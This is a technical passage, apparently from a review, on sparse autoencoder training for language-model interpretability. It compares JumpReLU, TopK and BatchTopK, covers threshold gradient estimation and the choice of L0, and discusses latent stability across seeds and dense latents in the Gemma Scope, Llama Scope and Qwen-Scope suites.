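$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, z_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i).$$

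The factor $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the probability density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold, which measures how many tokens a small move would affect. The bracket gives the average effect on each of them. Its first term is the reconstruction error that silencing the latent would add, and $\lambda$ is the penalty that silencing it would save. (For a token exactly at the threshold, the formula counts the latent at half strength in $\hat{x}$.)

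In the one-feature example, the bracket reduces to $\theta^2 - \lambda$. This is negative when $\theta$ is below $\sqrt{\lambda}$ and positive when it is above, so gradient descent moves the threshold toward $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Real latents overlap, and the benefit of one latent depends on how much of the activation the others reconstruct. A separate threshold for each latent can therefore be useful.

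### Estimating the slope from a batch

Training code cannot average over all text, so it has to estimate the slope from one batch of tokens. The method is a straight-through estimator. The SAE applies the exact jump when it computes its output, but when the code works backwards through the network to find gradients, it replaces the missing derivative with a substitute. The substitute is nonzero only when a pre-activation lies within a narrow window around the threshold. With the rectangular window that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used, the gradient for one threshold over a batch of $N$ tokens is

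$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{|z_i - \theta_i| < \varepsilon/2} \Big( 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) - \lambda \Big),$$

where the sum runs over the tokens inside the window and $\varepsilon$ is the window's width, or bandwidth.

This is a form of kernel density estimation, a standard statistical method. The number of tokens in the window, divided by $N\varepsilon$, estimates the density $p_i(\theta_i)$, and the terms in the sum estimate the bracketed expression. The substitute derivative therefore leads to an estimate of the true slope of the average loss.

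JumpReLU's sparsity penalty gives no gradient to the encoder and decoder weights, so they learn only to reduce reconstruction error. The thresholds control sparsity. TopK also trains the weights to reduce reconstruction error, but it controls sparsity by keeping the k largest activations instead of learning thresholds.

### The bandwidth

Both Gemma Scope releases use a bandwidth of $\varepsilon = 0.001$, which Lieberum and colleagues chose after testing other values at several layers and sites. A larger bandwidth gives steady but biased gradient estimates, and the resulting SAEs are sparse but reconstruct less well than they could. If the bandwidth is too small, the estimates are so noisy that the thresholds fail to train, and the SAEs are not sparse.

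For example, if 0.2% of tokens have a pre-activation within a window of width 0.001 around a latent's threshold, about eight tokens contribute to the estimate in a batch of 4,096, the size used for Gemma Scope. With a window a tenth as wide, the average is less than one, and nearly half of all batches give no signal. A window of width 0.1 includes far more tokens, but around a threshold of 0.032 it extends from below zero to 0.082, and most of those tokens provide little information about what happens at the threshold.

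The value 0.001 depends on Gemma Scope's scaling of the activations. At Llama Scope's larger scale, the equivalent bandwidth would be about 0.064.

The shape of the window matters much less. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried triangular, Gaussian and Epanechnikov (parabolic) windows on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity hardly changed. Their code also trains the logarithm of each threshold, which keeps the threshold positive, and sets negative pre-activations to zero before applying the threshold, so that they cannot affect the gradient when a threshold is very small.

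### TopK replaces the penalty with a limit

A TopK SAE has no thresholds and no $\lambda$. On each token it keeps the $K$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero:

$$f(x) = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2.$$

The loss for a TopK SAE needs no sparsity term because the SAE cannot use more than $K$ latents on any input, though some builders add an auxiliary term to revive dead latents. The selected latents pass through unchanged and receive ordinary gradients, so TopK training doesn't require the gradient estimate at the jump, or the bandwidth tuning, that JumpReLU does.

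The main advantage of TopK is direct control over L0. A builder who wants an L0 of 50 sets $K = 50$, whereas with the JumpReLU loss above, they have to try several values of $\lambda$ to reach a chosen L0. However, JumpReLU takes less compute per step because it treats each latent separately, while TopK has to find the largest values among tens of thousands. Rajamanoharan and colleagues sped up this search with an approximate method, which was much faster and gave similar results.

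Llama Scope modifies the TopK ranking by multiplying each pre-activation by the length of its decoder column, so the columns don't have to be reset to unit length after every training step.

### Fixed and variable numbers of latents

TopK keeps the same number of latents for every token, whether the activation is simple or complicated. Suppose an SAE has four latents, with pre-activations of (3.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1) on one token and (2.0, 1.8, 1.5, 1.2) on another. For simplicity, assume that the decoder directions are perpendicular unit vectors and that each pre-activation is the correct value for its latent. Dropping a latent then adds the square of its pre-activation to the squared error.

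| Rule | Kept on the first token | Kept on the second token | Mean L0 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK with K = 2 | 3.0, 0.4 | 2.0, 1.8 | 2 | 0.10 + 3.69 = 3.79 |
| Threshold of 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.0, 1.8, 1.5 | 2 | 0.26 + 1.44 = 1.70 |

Both rules use four latents in total, but the threshold leaves less than half as much error as TopK. TopK keeps a value of 0.4 on the first token, which hardly reduces the error, and drops a value of 1.5 on the second because it has already used all the latents allowed for that token.

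*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces BatchTopK, which removes this rigidity while keeping direct control of L0. It keeps the $n \times K$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens. In this example, it keeps the four largest of the eight values (3.0, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5). The threshold of 1.3 gives the same result, but it has to be found first.

This rule is awkward to use after training because a latent's value on one token would depend on which other tokens were in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold, which they set by averaging the smallest value kept in each batch (1.5 in the example) over many batches. A trained BatchTopK SAE is thus a JumpReLU SAE in which all the latents share one threshold.

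*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of the penalty $\lambda$. TopK amounts to a separate $\lambda$ for each token, and BatchTopK to one $\lambda$ for the whole batch. On the first token in the example, TopK keeps a latent that removes 0.16 of squared error and drops one that would remove 0.09, so its implied $\lambda$ lies between those numbers. On the second token, it lies between 2.25 and 3.24, so a latent has to remove at least 14 times as much squared error to be active as on the first. BatchTopK applies the same $\lambda$, between 1.44 and 2.25, to both tokens. JumpReLU also has one $\lambda$ for all tokens, but the builder chooses it in advance, which determines L0.

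Real activations do seem to need different numbers of latents. Bussmann and colleagues found that a BatchTopK SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few latents were beginning-of-sequence markers, which Gemma Scope and Llama Scope exclude from training, so part of that variation does not apply to these suites.

### Llama Scope's switch from TopK to a threshold

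Llama Scope trains its SAEs using TopK with $K = 50$, then replaces the ranking with a single threshold for each SAE, chosen so that 50 latents fire on average over the training distribution. The resulting SAE is a JumpReLU SAE whose latents all share one threshold, whereas each latent in a Gemma Scope SAE has its own.

Llama Scope gives two reasons for training with TopK and then switching to a JumpReLU threshold. Fixing L0 during training is more intuitive, because a researcher can set it and watch the reconstruction improve. At inference, a threshold lets each latent activate independently of the others. Under TopK, a latent can go silent because other latents are stronger, even though its own pre-activation has not changed. This complicates experiments that suppress one latent and observe the rest, since a latent just below the cutoff may become active in its place.

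To check whether the switch did any harm, the group evaluated its residual-stream SAEs at all 32 layers with both rules. Sparsity and reconstruction error were nearly identical. The group did not test the attention, MLP or transcoder positions, or examine whether individual latents became easier or harder to interpret.

If tokens need different numbers of latents, as in the toy example, the threshold should have improved the reconstructions, not just left them unharmed. It didn't, possibly because the latents had adapted to a fixed limit of 50 per token during training, and letting the number vary afterwards came too late to help. BatchTopK lets the number vary from the start of training, and it does beat TopK.

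### JumpReLU and TopK on the same model

The most extensive direct comparison comes from the JumpReLU paper. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on the base version of Gemma 2 9B, at layers 9, 20 and 31 and at all three sites, using 8 billion tokens for each SAE. Besides JumpReLU and TopK, they included Gated SAEs, an earlier design from the same group that uses one calculation to choose the active latents and another to set their values.

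Each design was trained at a range of sparsity levels and compared by plotting delta loss against L0. At a given L0, the JumpReLU SAEs were consistently more faithful than the Gated SAEs and at least as faithful as the TopK SAEs, often slightly more so. The JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both had few dead latents, though the TopK SAEs used an auxiliary loss to reduce them and the JumpReLU SAEs did not. Dense latents were more common in both than in the Gated SAEs.

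The group also tested whether the gain in fidelity came with a loss of interpretability. Five people judged whether each of 405 latents had a single meaning, without knowing which design it came from. The ratings were similar for all three designs. But with 135 latents per design, the margin of error on any percentage is up to about 8 points, so there could still be a modest difference.

A larger, automated test covered 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Google's Gemini Flash model wrote an explanation of each latent from example texts, then used the explanation to predict how strongly the latent fired on each token. The average correlation with the true values was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs, but scores varied far more within each design than between designs. The model made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the explanations, which is easier than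 predicting activations on new texts.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU a mild improvement, which fits their data. They invented the method and tested it thoroughly on only one language model, though they report very similar results from preliminary experiments on the Pythia models.

Bussmann and colleagues found less favourable results for JumpReLU in a second comparison. They trained SAEs for 1 billion tokens on the residual streams of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, with $K$ at 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK beat TopK on both models. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK also beat JumpReLU at every sparsity level, with lower reconstruction error and a smaller increase in the model's loss. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error at every sparsity level, but JumpReLU increased the model's loss less, except at $K = 16$.

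This comparison also has weaknesses. Its SAEs were trained on an eighth as many tokens as those in the JumpReLU paper, and it tested only one layer of each model. The team used a bandwidth of 0.001 but didn't report how they scaled the activations. DeepMind chose that bandwidth for a particular activation scale, so if the team's scale was different, the JumpReLU baselines may have been poorly tuned.

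Bussmann and colleagues also criticise the JumpReLU paper for comparing SAEs with significantly different L0 values. For some comparisons, the paper used the SAEs from its sweep that came closest to a target L0. The objection is fair for the human ratings, which used the SAEs with L0 nearest to 20, 75 and 150. It applies less to the main result on fidelity, because curves of delta loss against L0 allow a comparison at equal sparsity even when no two SAEs have exactly the same L0.

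Llama Scope adds little to this dispute because it compared TopK only with the older ReLU design with an L1 penalty. TopK cut L0 from about 150 to 50. That is a strong reason to abandon the older design, but not to prefer TopK to JumpReLU, which also removes weak activations without shrinking the rest. Llama Scope also had GPT-4o score 768 latents for having a single clear meaning, and found no significant difference between TopK and ReLU.

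Neither Gemma Scope nor Llama Scope trains both JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B. Their published scores can't be used to compare the two methods, because the suites also differ in language model, training text, width and definition of explained variance. Existing direct comparisons suggest that JumpReLU, BatchTopK and TopK are close in quality, with a small advantage for JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which let the number of active latents vary from token to token.

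### Whether a second training run finds the same latents

Fidelity scores do not measure whether an SAE would learn the same latents if trained again. Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If a different seed produces different latents, a particular latent depends partly on chance.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, with only the seeds differing. An algorithm then matched the latents in each pair of SAEs one-to-one to maximize their overall similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

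For SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia 160M, a small research model, only 42% of the latents were shared across seeds. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Llama Scope's larger dictionaries have the same width, and its language model is a close relative of Llama 3 8B. Adding more seeds increased the share of latents with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no match in the other eight.

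On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents between seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in common, but they used ReLU SAEs and smaller dictionaries. In Paulo and Belrose's tests on Pythia, wider dictionaries and larger values of $K$ reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

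They did not include JumpReLU, but the Gated result offers some evidence about it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that a Gated SAE whose two calculations share their weights is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE except for its training loss. Having a threshold therefore does not by itself make an SAE unstable. But Gated SAEs may be stable because of their L1 penalty, which JumpReLU SAEs train without.

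Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, however, fired on fragments of longer words. A concept missing from a dictionary may therefore still be present in the language model. Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat an SAE as one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a full list of the model's features.

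Paulo and Belrose also learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Two SAEs with the same shape and seed begin with identical weights, so some of the similarity between trained latents in neighbouring layers may be left over from initialization. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this helped an earlier study match Gemma Scope latents across layers.

### What the unstable latents contain

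Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the stability of individual latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on a middle layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained one with a similar decoder direction. On average, about 75% did. Most latents had a match in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none, and the first group was larger.

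This 75% is not directly comparable with the 42% on Pythia, because Gerasimov and colleagues ignored the encoder directions and used dictionaries that were half as wide and trained on a different model and site.

The unstable latents mattered less to both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, so the team removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate. Removing the stable latents still did much more harm. The study reports the same contrast across several SAE designs, including JumpReLU. Explanations of unstable latents tended to mention spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents, whose explanations more often described phrases and broader groups of meanings.

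Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability arises because two dictionaries can describe the same region of activation space with different sets of axes. In four dimensions, for example, two sets of perpendicular axes can be arranged so that no axis from one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any axis from the other. By the usual test, the two dictionaries would share no latents, although both describe the space completely.

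The unstable latents from different seeds spanned similar regions, which supports this account. But this overlap is weaker evidence than it would be if the regions were small, because their effective dimension was around 60% of the full space, compared with about 80% for the stable latents.

The team also built a more stable SAE by pooling the latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 that recurred most often across runs and briefly training the result. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. However, the method requires training several SAEs to obtain one, which would take a lot of compute for a suite with hundreds.

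### More data and tied directions

Some of the disagreement between runs comes from stopping training too early. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares the latents of SAEs trained on different amounts of data with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference at the smaller amounts, so a good reconstruction score doesn't mean that the individual latents have settled.

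More training data alone may not be enough to make different runs learn the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs converge on the same latents as training data grows, but their proof assumes, among other things, that the training loss has a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents. If several dictionaries are equally good, different runs can settle on different ones however much data they see. Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs were each trained on 8 billion tokens, as many as most Gemma Scope SAEs, and still shared fewer than half their latents.

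Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, try to narrow the set of possible solutions. In a standard SAE, a latent's encoder and decoder directions can diverge during training. They found that the inner product of the two was near 1 for many latents and near 0 for many others. Latents with a higher inner product were more likely to appear in a second SAE (a correlation of 0.65) and were somewhat easier to interpret (0.32).

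Their method fixes the inner product at 1 for every latent. Instead of training an encoder row directly, it trains a free vector $a_i$ and adds just enough of the decoder direction $d_i$:

$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\, d_i.$$

The inner product of $w_i$ with $d_i$ is $a_i \cdot d_i + 1 - a_i \cdot d_i = 1$ for any $a_i$. The encoder can still differ from the decoder in every direction perpendicular to $d_i$, which may be necessary to distinguish overlapping features.

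On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, this made both ReLU and TopK SAEs more consistent across seeds and brought the number of dead latents close to zero. The experiments did not include JumpReLU. Most of the SAEs were trained on only 50 million tokens, though the gains in reconstruction and dead latents held at 500 million. Gemma Scope's SAEs start with an inner product of exactly 1, because each encoder row begins as a copy of a unit-length decoder column, but nothing in their training keeps it at 1.

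### What the later suites chose

Google DeepMind kept JumpReLU for Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues again cite its slightly better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, and add that its loss is easy to modify. The straight-through estimator works for any penalty based on which latents fire, including the two that Gemma Scope 2 uses, one on departures from a chosen L0 and one on dense latents.

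The first of these changes removes much of TopK's practical advantage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B using a penalty with a target L0. The SAEs finished close to their targets, with about the same fidelity as ordinary JumpReLU SAEs of equal sparsity. A builder can therefore set a target L0 of 100 and still let the number of active latents vary between tokens.

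With Gemma Scope 2, researchers can also study stability across random seeds without training any SAEs. It includes SAEs trained from several seeds on four selected layers of each model, at one combination of width and L0. A researcher who finds an interesting latent in one of these SAEs can check whether it appears in those trained from other seeds.

*Qwen-Scope* gives no reason for choosing TopK over JumpReLU. TopK was probably attractive because setting $K$ to 50 or 100 gives the same sparsity at every layer of seven quite different models, without having to tune a penalty. The Qwen Team also kept the TopK rule after training, which affects how it compares benchmarks. For each question, the team lists the latents that are active on the last token. With a fixed $K$, a trivial question and a complicated one normally contribute the same number of latents, so the number for a single question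 does not indicate its complexity.

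## Choosing how many latents fire on each token

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues chose the penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent and let training determine L0, the average number of latents active per token. They repeated the training with several values of $\lambda$. He and colleagues instead fixed L0 at 50 for every site and layer in Llama Scope, regardless of how much another active latent would have improved reconstruction there.

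### A fixed price or a fixed number

In a JumpReLU SAE, $\lambda$ sets how useful a latent must be to fire, and L0 is the number of latents that meet this requirement. Scaling the activations equalises the requirement across layers, but L0 can still differ because one layer's activations may consist of a few strong features and another's of many moderate ones.

Suppose the activations at two layers have a squared length of 1, and each feature has its own latent, perpendicular to all the others. In layer A, 20 features account for 4% of the squared length each and 400 more for 0.05% each. In layer B, 100 features account for 0.9% each and 200 more for 0.05% each. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.001$ per active latent, a latent fires if its feature accounts for more than 0.1% of the squared length.

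| Rule | L0 in layer A | L0 in layer B | Error in layer A | Error in layer B | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.001$ | 20 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| $K = 60$ | 60 | 60 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

Both rules use 120 latents in total. A fixed $K$ uses 40 of them on features in layer A that hardly matter and leaves out 40 useful features in layer B. Its advantage is that layers are automatically compared at equal sparsity.

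At one site, the same sparsity coefficient can give a similar L0 across dictionary widths. In the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, $\lambda = 0.0006$ gave an L0 of about 50 in dictionaries from 16K to 512K latents.

### What a sweep buys

Gemma Scope has about five SAEs with different L0s for each combination of model, layer, site and width. Lieberum and colleagues needed this range to plot fidelity against sparsity, and it also lets users choose an L0 that suits their work. Someone who inserts reconstructions at many layers at once needs a small error at each and may prefer a high L0, while someone who reads through the active latents by hand may prefer a low one. Researchers can also repeat an experiment at another L0 to check that the result doesn't depend on the setting.

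Each additional setting requires another full training run for each network, although the runs can share stored activations. With five settings, Llama Scope would have needed 1,280 networks instead of 256.

Users of Gemma Scope have to pick one SAE from each sweep. They usually choose a target L0 and take the SAE closest to it, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did for their human ratings. SAELens, an open-source library for training and loading SAEs, also offers a preselected "canonical" set with one SAE per combination, so users who load it don't choose the L0 themselves.

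### A penalty with a target

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues replaced the fixed price with a penalty on departures from a target $L^*$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\,\big(L_0 - L^*\big)^2.$$

Here $L_0$ is the number of latents active on a token. They write that the factor $2/L^*$ makes the gradient roughly match that of the old penalty, $\lambda L_0$, when L0 is twice the target. The formula actually makes the two penalties equal in value at that point, while the gradient is four times as large. With a target of 50:

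| L0 | Linear penalty | Its slope | Quadratic penalty | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $25\lambda$ | $\lambda$ | $25\lambda$ | $-2\lambda$ |
| 50 | $50\lambda$ | $\lambda$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| 62.5 | $62.5\lambda$ | $\lambda$ | $6.25\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |
| 100 | $100\lambda$ | $\lambda$ | $100\lambda$ | $4\lambda$ |

The slope matters more than the value because it determines how much one more active latent adds to the loss. A factor of $1/(2L^*)$ would have made the slopes equal at an L0 of 100. As written, they are equal at 62.5, a quarter above the target. The discrepancy doesn't damage the method, but anyone who reuses a coefficient from the first Gemma Scope will penalize additional latents more strongly than the description suggests.

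With the quadratic penalty, L0 should settle slightly above the target, because the penalty's slope is zero at the target and more latents nearly always reduce the error a little. If the linear penalty would have produced an L0 of 62.5 at a site, the quadratic penalty with the same $\lambda$ and a target of 50 would produce about 62.5 too. A larger $\lambda$ holds L0 closer to the target.

With this scaling, a builder can use the same coefficient for every target in a suite. The penalty's slope is $4\lambda(L_0/L^* - 1)$, which for a given $\lambda$ depends only on the ratio of L0 to its target. In their earlier experiment, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had used $\lambda(L_0/L^* - 1)^2$. At twice the target, the slope of that penalty is $2\lambda/L^*$, which is 15 times as steep for a target of 10 as for one of 150.

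A squared penalty can also discourage variation between tokens. Averaged over many tokens,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(L_0 - L^*)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[L_0] - L^*\big)^2 + \text{Var}(L_0).$$

Suppose half the tokens use 20 latents and half use 80. The average equals a target of 50, but the penalty is $36\lambda$ per token. The linear penalty would be the same for this mixture as for 50 latents on every token. If training applies the new penalty to each token separately, it pushes a JumpReLU SAE partway towards TopK's fixed number of latents per token. Averaging L0 over the batch before squaring would avoid this. McDougall and colleagues write the formula for a single activation and don't discuss averaging.

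Most layers have only two released targets, 10 and 100, so users who want a value in between have fewer options than in the first Gemma Scope. The networks that span several layers have targets of 50 and 150, and 150 is the highest in the suite.

### How a low L0 can spoil a dictionary

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, so choosing one from a sweep is not a matter of preference, and that an SAE trained below the correct value learns the wrong directions.

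Their simplest example has two perpendicular features of strength 1. Only the first is present on 40% of tokens, both are present on another 40%, and neither is present on the rest. The SAE can use only one latent per token. If that latent points exactly along the first feature, the reconstruction is perfect when that feature is alone but misses the second feature when both are present. The average squared error is $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$.

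Tilting the latent about 34 degrees towards the second feature lowers the average error. When the first feature is alone, the reconstruction wrongly includes some of the second, and the error is 0.31. When both are present, the latent captures most of each, and the error is 0.08. The average falls to $0.4 \times (0.31 + 0.08)$, or about 0.15. Training on reconstruction error therefore favours a latent that matches neither feature.

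Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. In one experiment, five perpendicular features each appeared 40% of the time, for a true L0 of 2, and one of them was correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They started another SAE at the correct solution, but training it with an L0 of 1.8 moved it away from that solution. The latents for the four features each gained a component of the fifth, with the same sign as the correlation. In a language model, a negative correlation could give a latent for French poetry a small, meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

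They also prove that, for a simplified SAE without biases, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum when L0 is too low. The proof explains only part of the experimental result. The slope it derives is proportional to the product of two features' strengths, which are both positive, so it predicts positive mixing between any two features that occur together. In the experiments, mixing disappeared when the correlation between features was zero and changed sign when the correlation did. The decoder bias probably explains the difference. It can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so other latents correct only the departures from that average, and those departures follow the correlation.

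A larger artificial dataset had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. In an SAE trained at an L0 of 5, every latent was contaminated. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also found bad solutions, but many latents were still correct. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for an SAE with the correct dictionary and the same L0 limit.

This result undermines plots of fidelity against sparsity, because they would rank the correct dictionary below the contaminated one. Published comparisons of JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK rely heavily on these plots. Bussmann and colleagues, for example, compared designs at $K$ between 16 and 64. If the correct value is well above that range, some of the advantage they measured could come from more effective mixing.

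Whether L0 falls or rises during training matters too. An SAE that began with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features, while one that began at 2 and rose to 11 never fully recovered. Llama Scope's training reduced $K$ from 4,096 to 50 over the first 10% of training. This avoids starting too low, but it can't help if 50 is itself too low.

### Looking for the right value

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure. It is the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions:

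$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|.$$

If one common feature leaks into many latents, their directions become more alike. Two otherwise perpendicular latents that each have a cosine of 0.3 with the same feature have a cosine of 0.09 with each other. For comparison, random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. On the artificial data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. Calculating it requires no labelled data, but finding the minimum requires training SAEs at a range of L0 values.

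The team ran such sweeps on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, training BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens each. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a simple classifier detects a labelled concept from a handful of latents. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, but the Gemma curve was nearly flat over a long range above 200, so for Gemma $c_{\text{dec}}$ could be used to rule out low values but not to identify the best one.

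At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reached its minimum at an L0 of around 200 and JumpReLU at 250 to 300. JumpReLU also did much better than BatchTopK in the probing tests when L0 was very high, probably because it has a separate threshold for each latent. At an L0 of 750, the BatchTopK SAE showed signs of being too dense for some latents and too sparse for others. If an SAE has only one threshold, there may be no value that suits every latent.

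Another advantage of JumpReLU on the artificial data was that L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of sparsity coefficients. If this also happens in language models, sweeping the coefficient could reveal the natural L0 of a site, while a fixed $K$ or a strong target would hide it. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used Anthropic's version of JumpReLU training, which has a different penalty from Gemma Scope's and lets the sparsity term adjust all the weights rather than only the thresholds.

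### How strong the case against low L0 is

The artificial experiments show convincingly that mixing can happen. The evidence from language models is less direct, because it consists of two measures that point to about the same L0. Probing could also improve at a higher L0 because latents fire on weaker instances of a concept, so a classifier misses fewer instances even if the latents' directions are no cleaner.

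Automated interpretability tests don't show the predicted damage. In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that latents in nearly all their SAEs became less interpretable as L0 rose, when each latent was weighted by how often it fired. McDougall and colleagues found that L0 had no significant effect on interpretability in Gemma 3 1B. But these tests measure whether an explanation predicts when a latent fires. A latent can fire in the right places even if its decoder direction contains a little of several other features, so the results don't directly rebut the prediction. That contamination would matter most for steering a model by adding the direction to its activations.

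Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most open SAEs have too low an L0, since values below 100 are very common on Neuronpedia. If the correct L0 is around 200, as they estimate, every SAE in Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope is too sparse, and every L0 target in Gemma Scope 2 is too low. But they tested only a few layers of two small models at one width, which is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. They also did not test plain TopK, although they expect it to behave like BatchTopK.

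The best L0 is probably also higher for a wide dictionary than for a narrow one at the same site. When the team gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. But Llama Scope used an L0 of 50 for both of its widths, and Gemma Scope 2 used the same L0 targets for 16K and 256K latents.

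Several methods try to choose L0 automatically. MDL-SAEs use the width and L0 that describe the activations most compactly, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that this method only compares SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction quality, so it can't select L0 at a given width. AFA SAEs add latents on each token until their combined length is close to that of the activation, which tends to produce a much higher L0 than most users consider practical. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own method adjusts L0 during training to minimise $c_{\text{dec}}$. It worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. For now they recommend using $c_{\text{dec}}$ alongside sparse probing, mainly to detect an L0 that is clearly too low.

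### Why some latents fire all the time

Raising L0 also makes dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, more common in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that less than 0.06% of latents were dense in SAEs with 131,072 latents, which is at most 78 per SAE. These few latents can still be a large share of those a user sees on any one token. If 78 latents each fired on 30% of tokens, about 23 of them would be active on each token on average.

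When Lieberum and colleagues increased the dictionary width from 16K to 512K, most latents fired less often, but a cluster of them still fired very frequently.

Smith and colleagues trace the problem to the L0 penalty. If latent $i$ fires on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, the average L0 is

$$\mathbb{E}[L_0] = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i.$$

One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to this sum as 500 latents that each fire on 0.1% of them. The penalty controls only the total, not how it is spread across latents. TopK has the same weakness because $K$ also fixes only the total.

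The main argument for treating dense latents as defects is that people and language models struggle to explain them. Interpretability scores fell as firing frequency rose in Smith and colleagues' tests, and McDougall and colleagues found a slight decline in Gemma 3 1B. Unweighted averages hide this because so few latents are dense, so Smith and colleagues recommend weighting scores by firing frequency. They give the extreme example of an SAE in which nearly all the latents detect specific pairs of words and a few dense ones do all the rest of the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent even though the latents that do most of the reconstruction would be uninterpretable.

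### Evidence that dense latents carry real signals

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from the training method or from the language model. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The result was the same at two widths. Longer training also did not reduce the number of dense latents.

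The dense latents depend on a particular part of the activation space, so they aren't purely a training artefact. However, the language model may not use that part for anything.

Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions, which suggests that each pair represents one quantity that can be positive or negative. An SAE's latents can't be negative, so representing such a quantity takes two of them, one for each sign. If the quantity is rarely close to zero, one of the pair is active on almost every token.

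Sun and colleagues then examined what the dense latents in Gemma Scope's SAEs for the 2B model represent. Some track position, such as the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. A model needs this information on every token, for instance to predict when a sentence will end with a full stop. Others, in early layers, separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words, though only moderately well.

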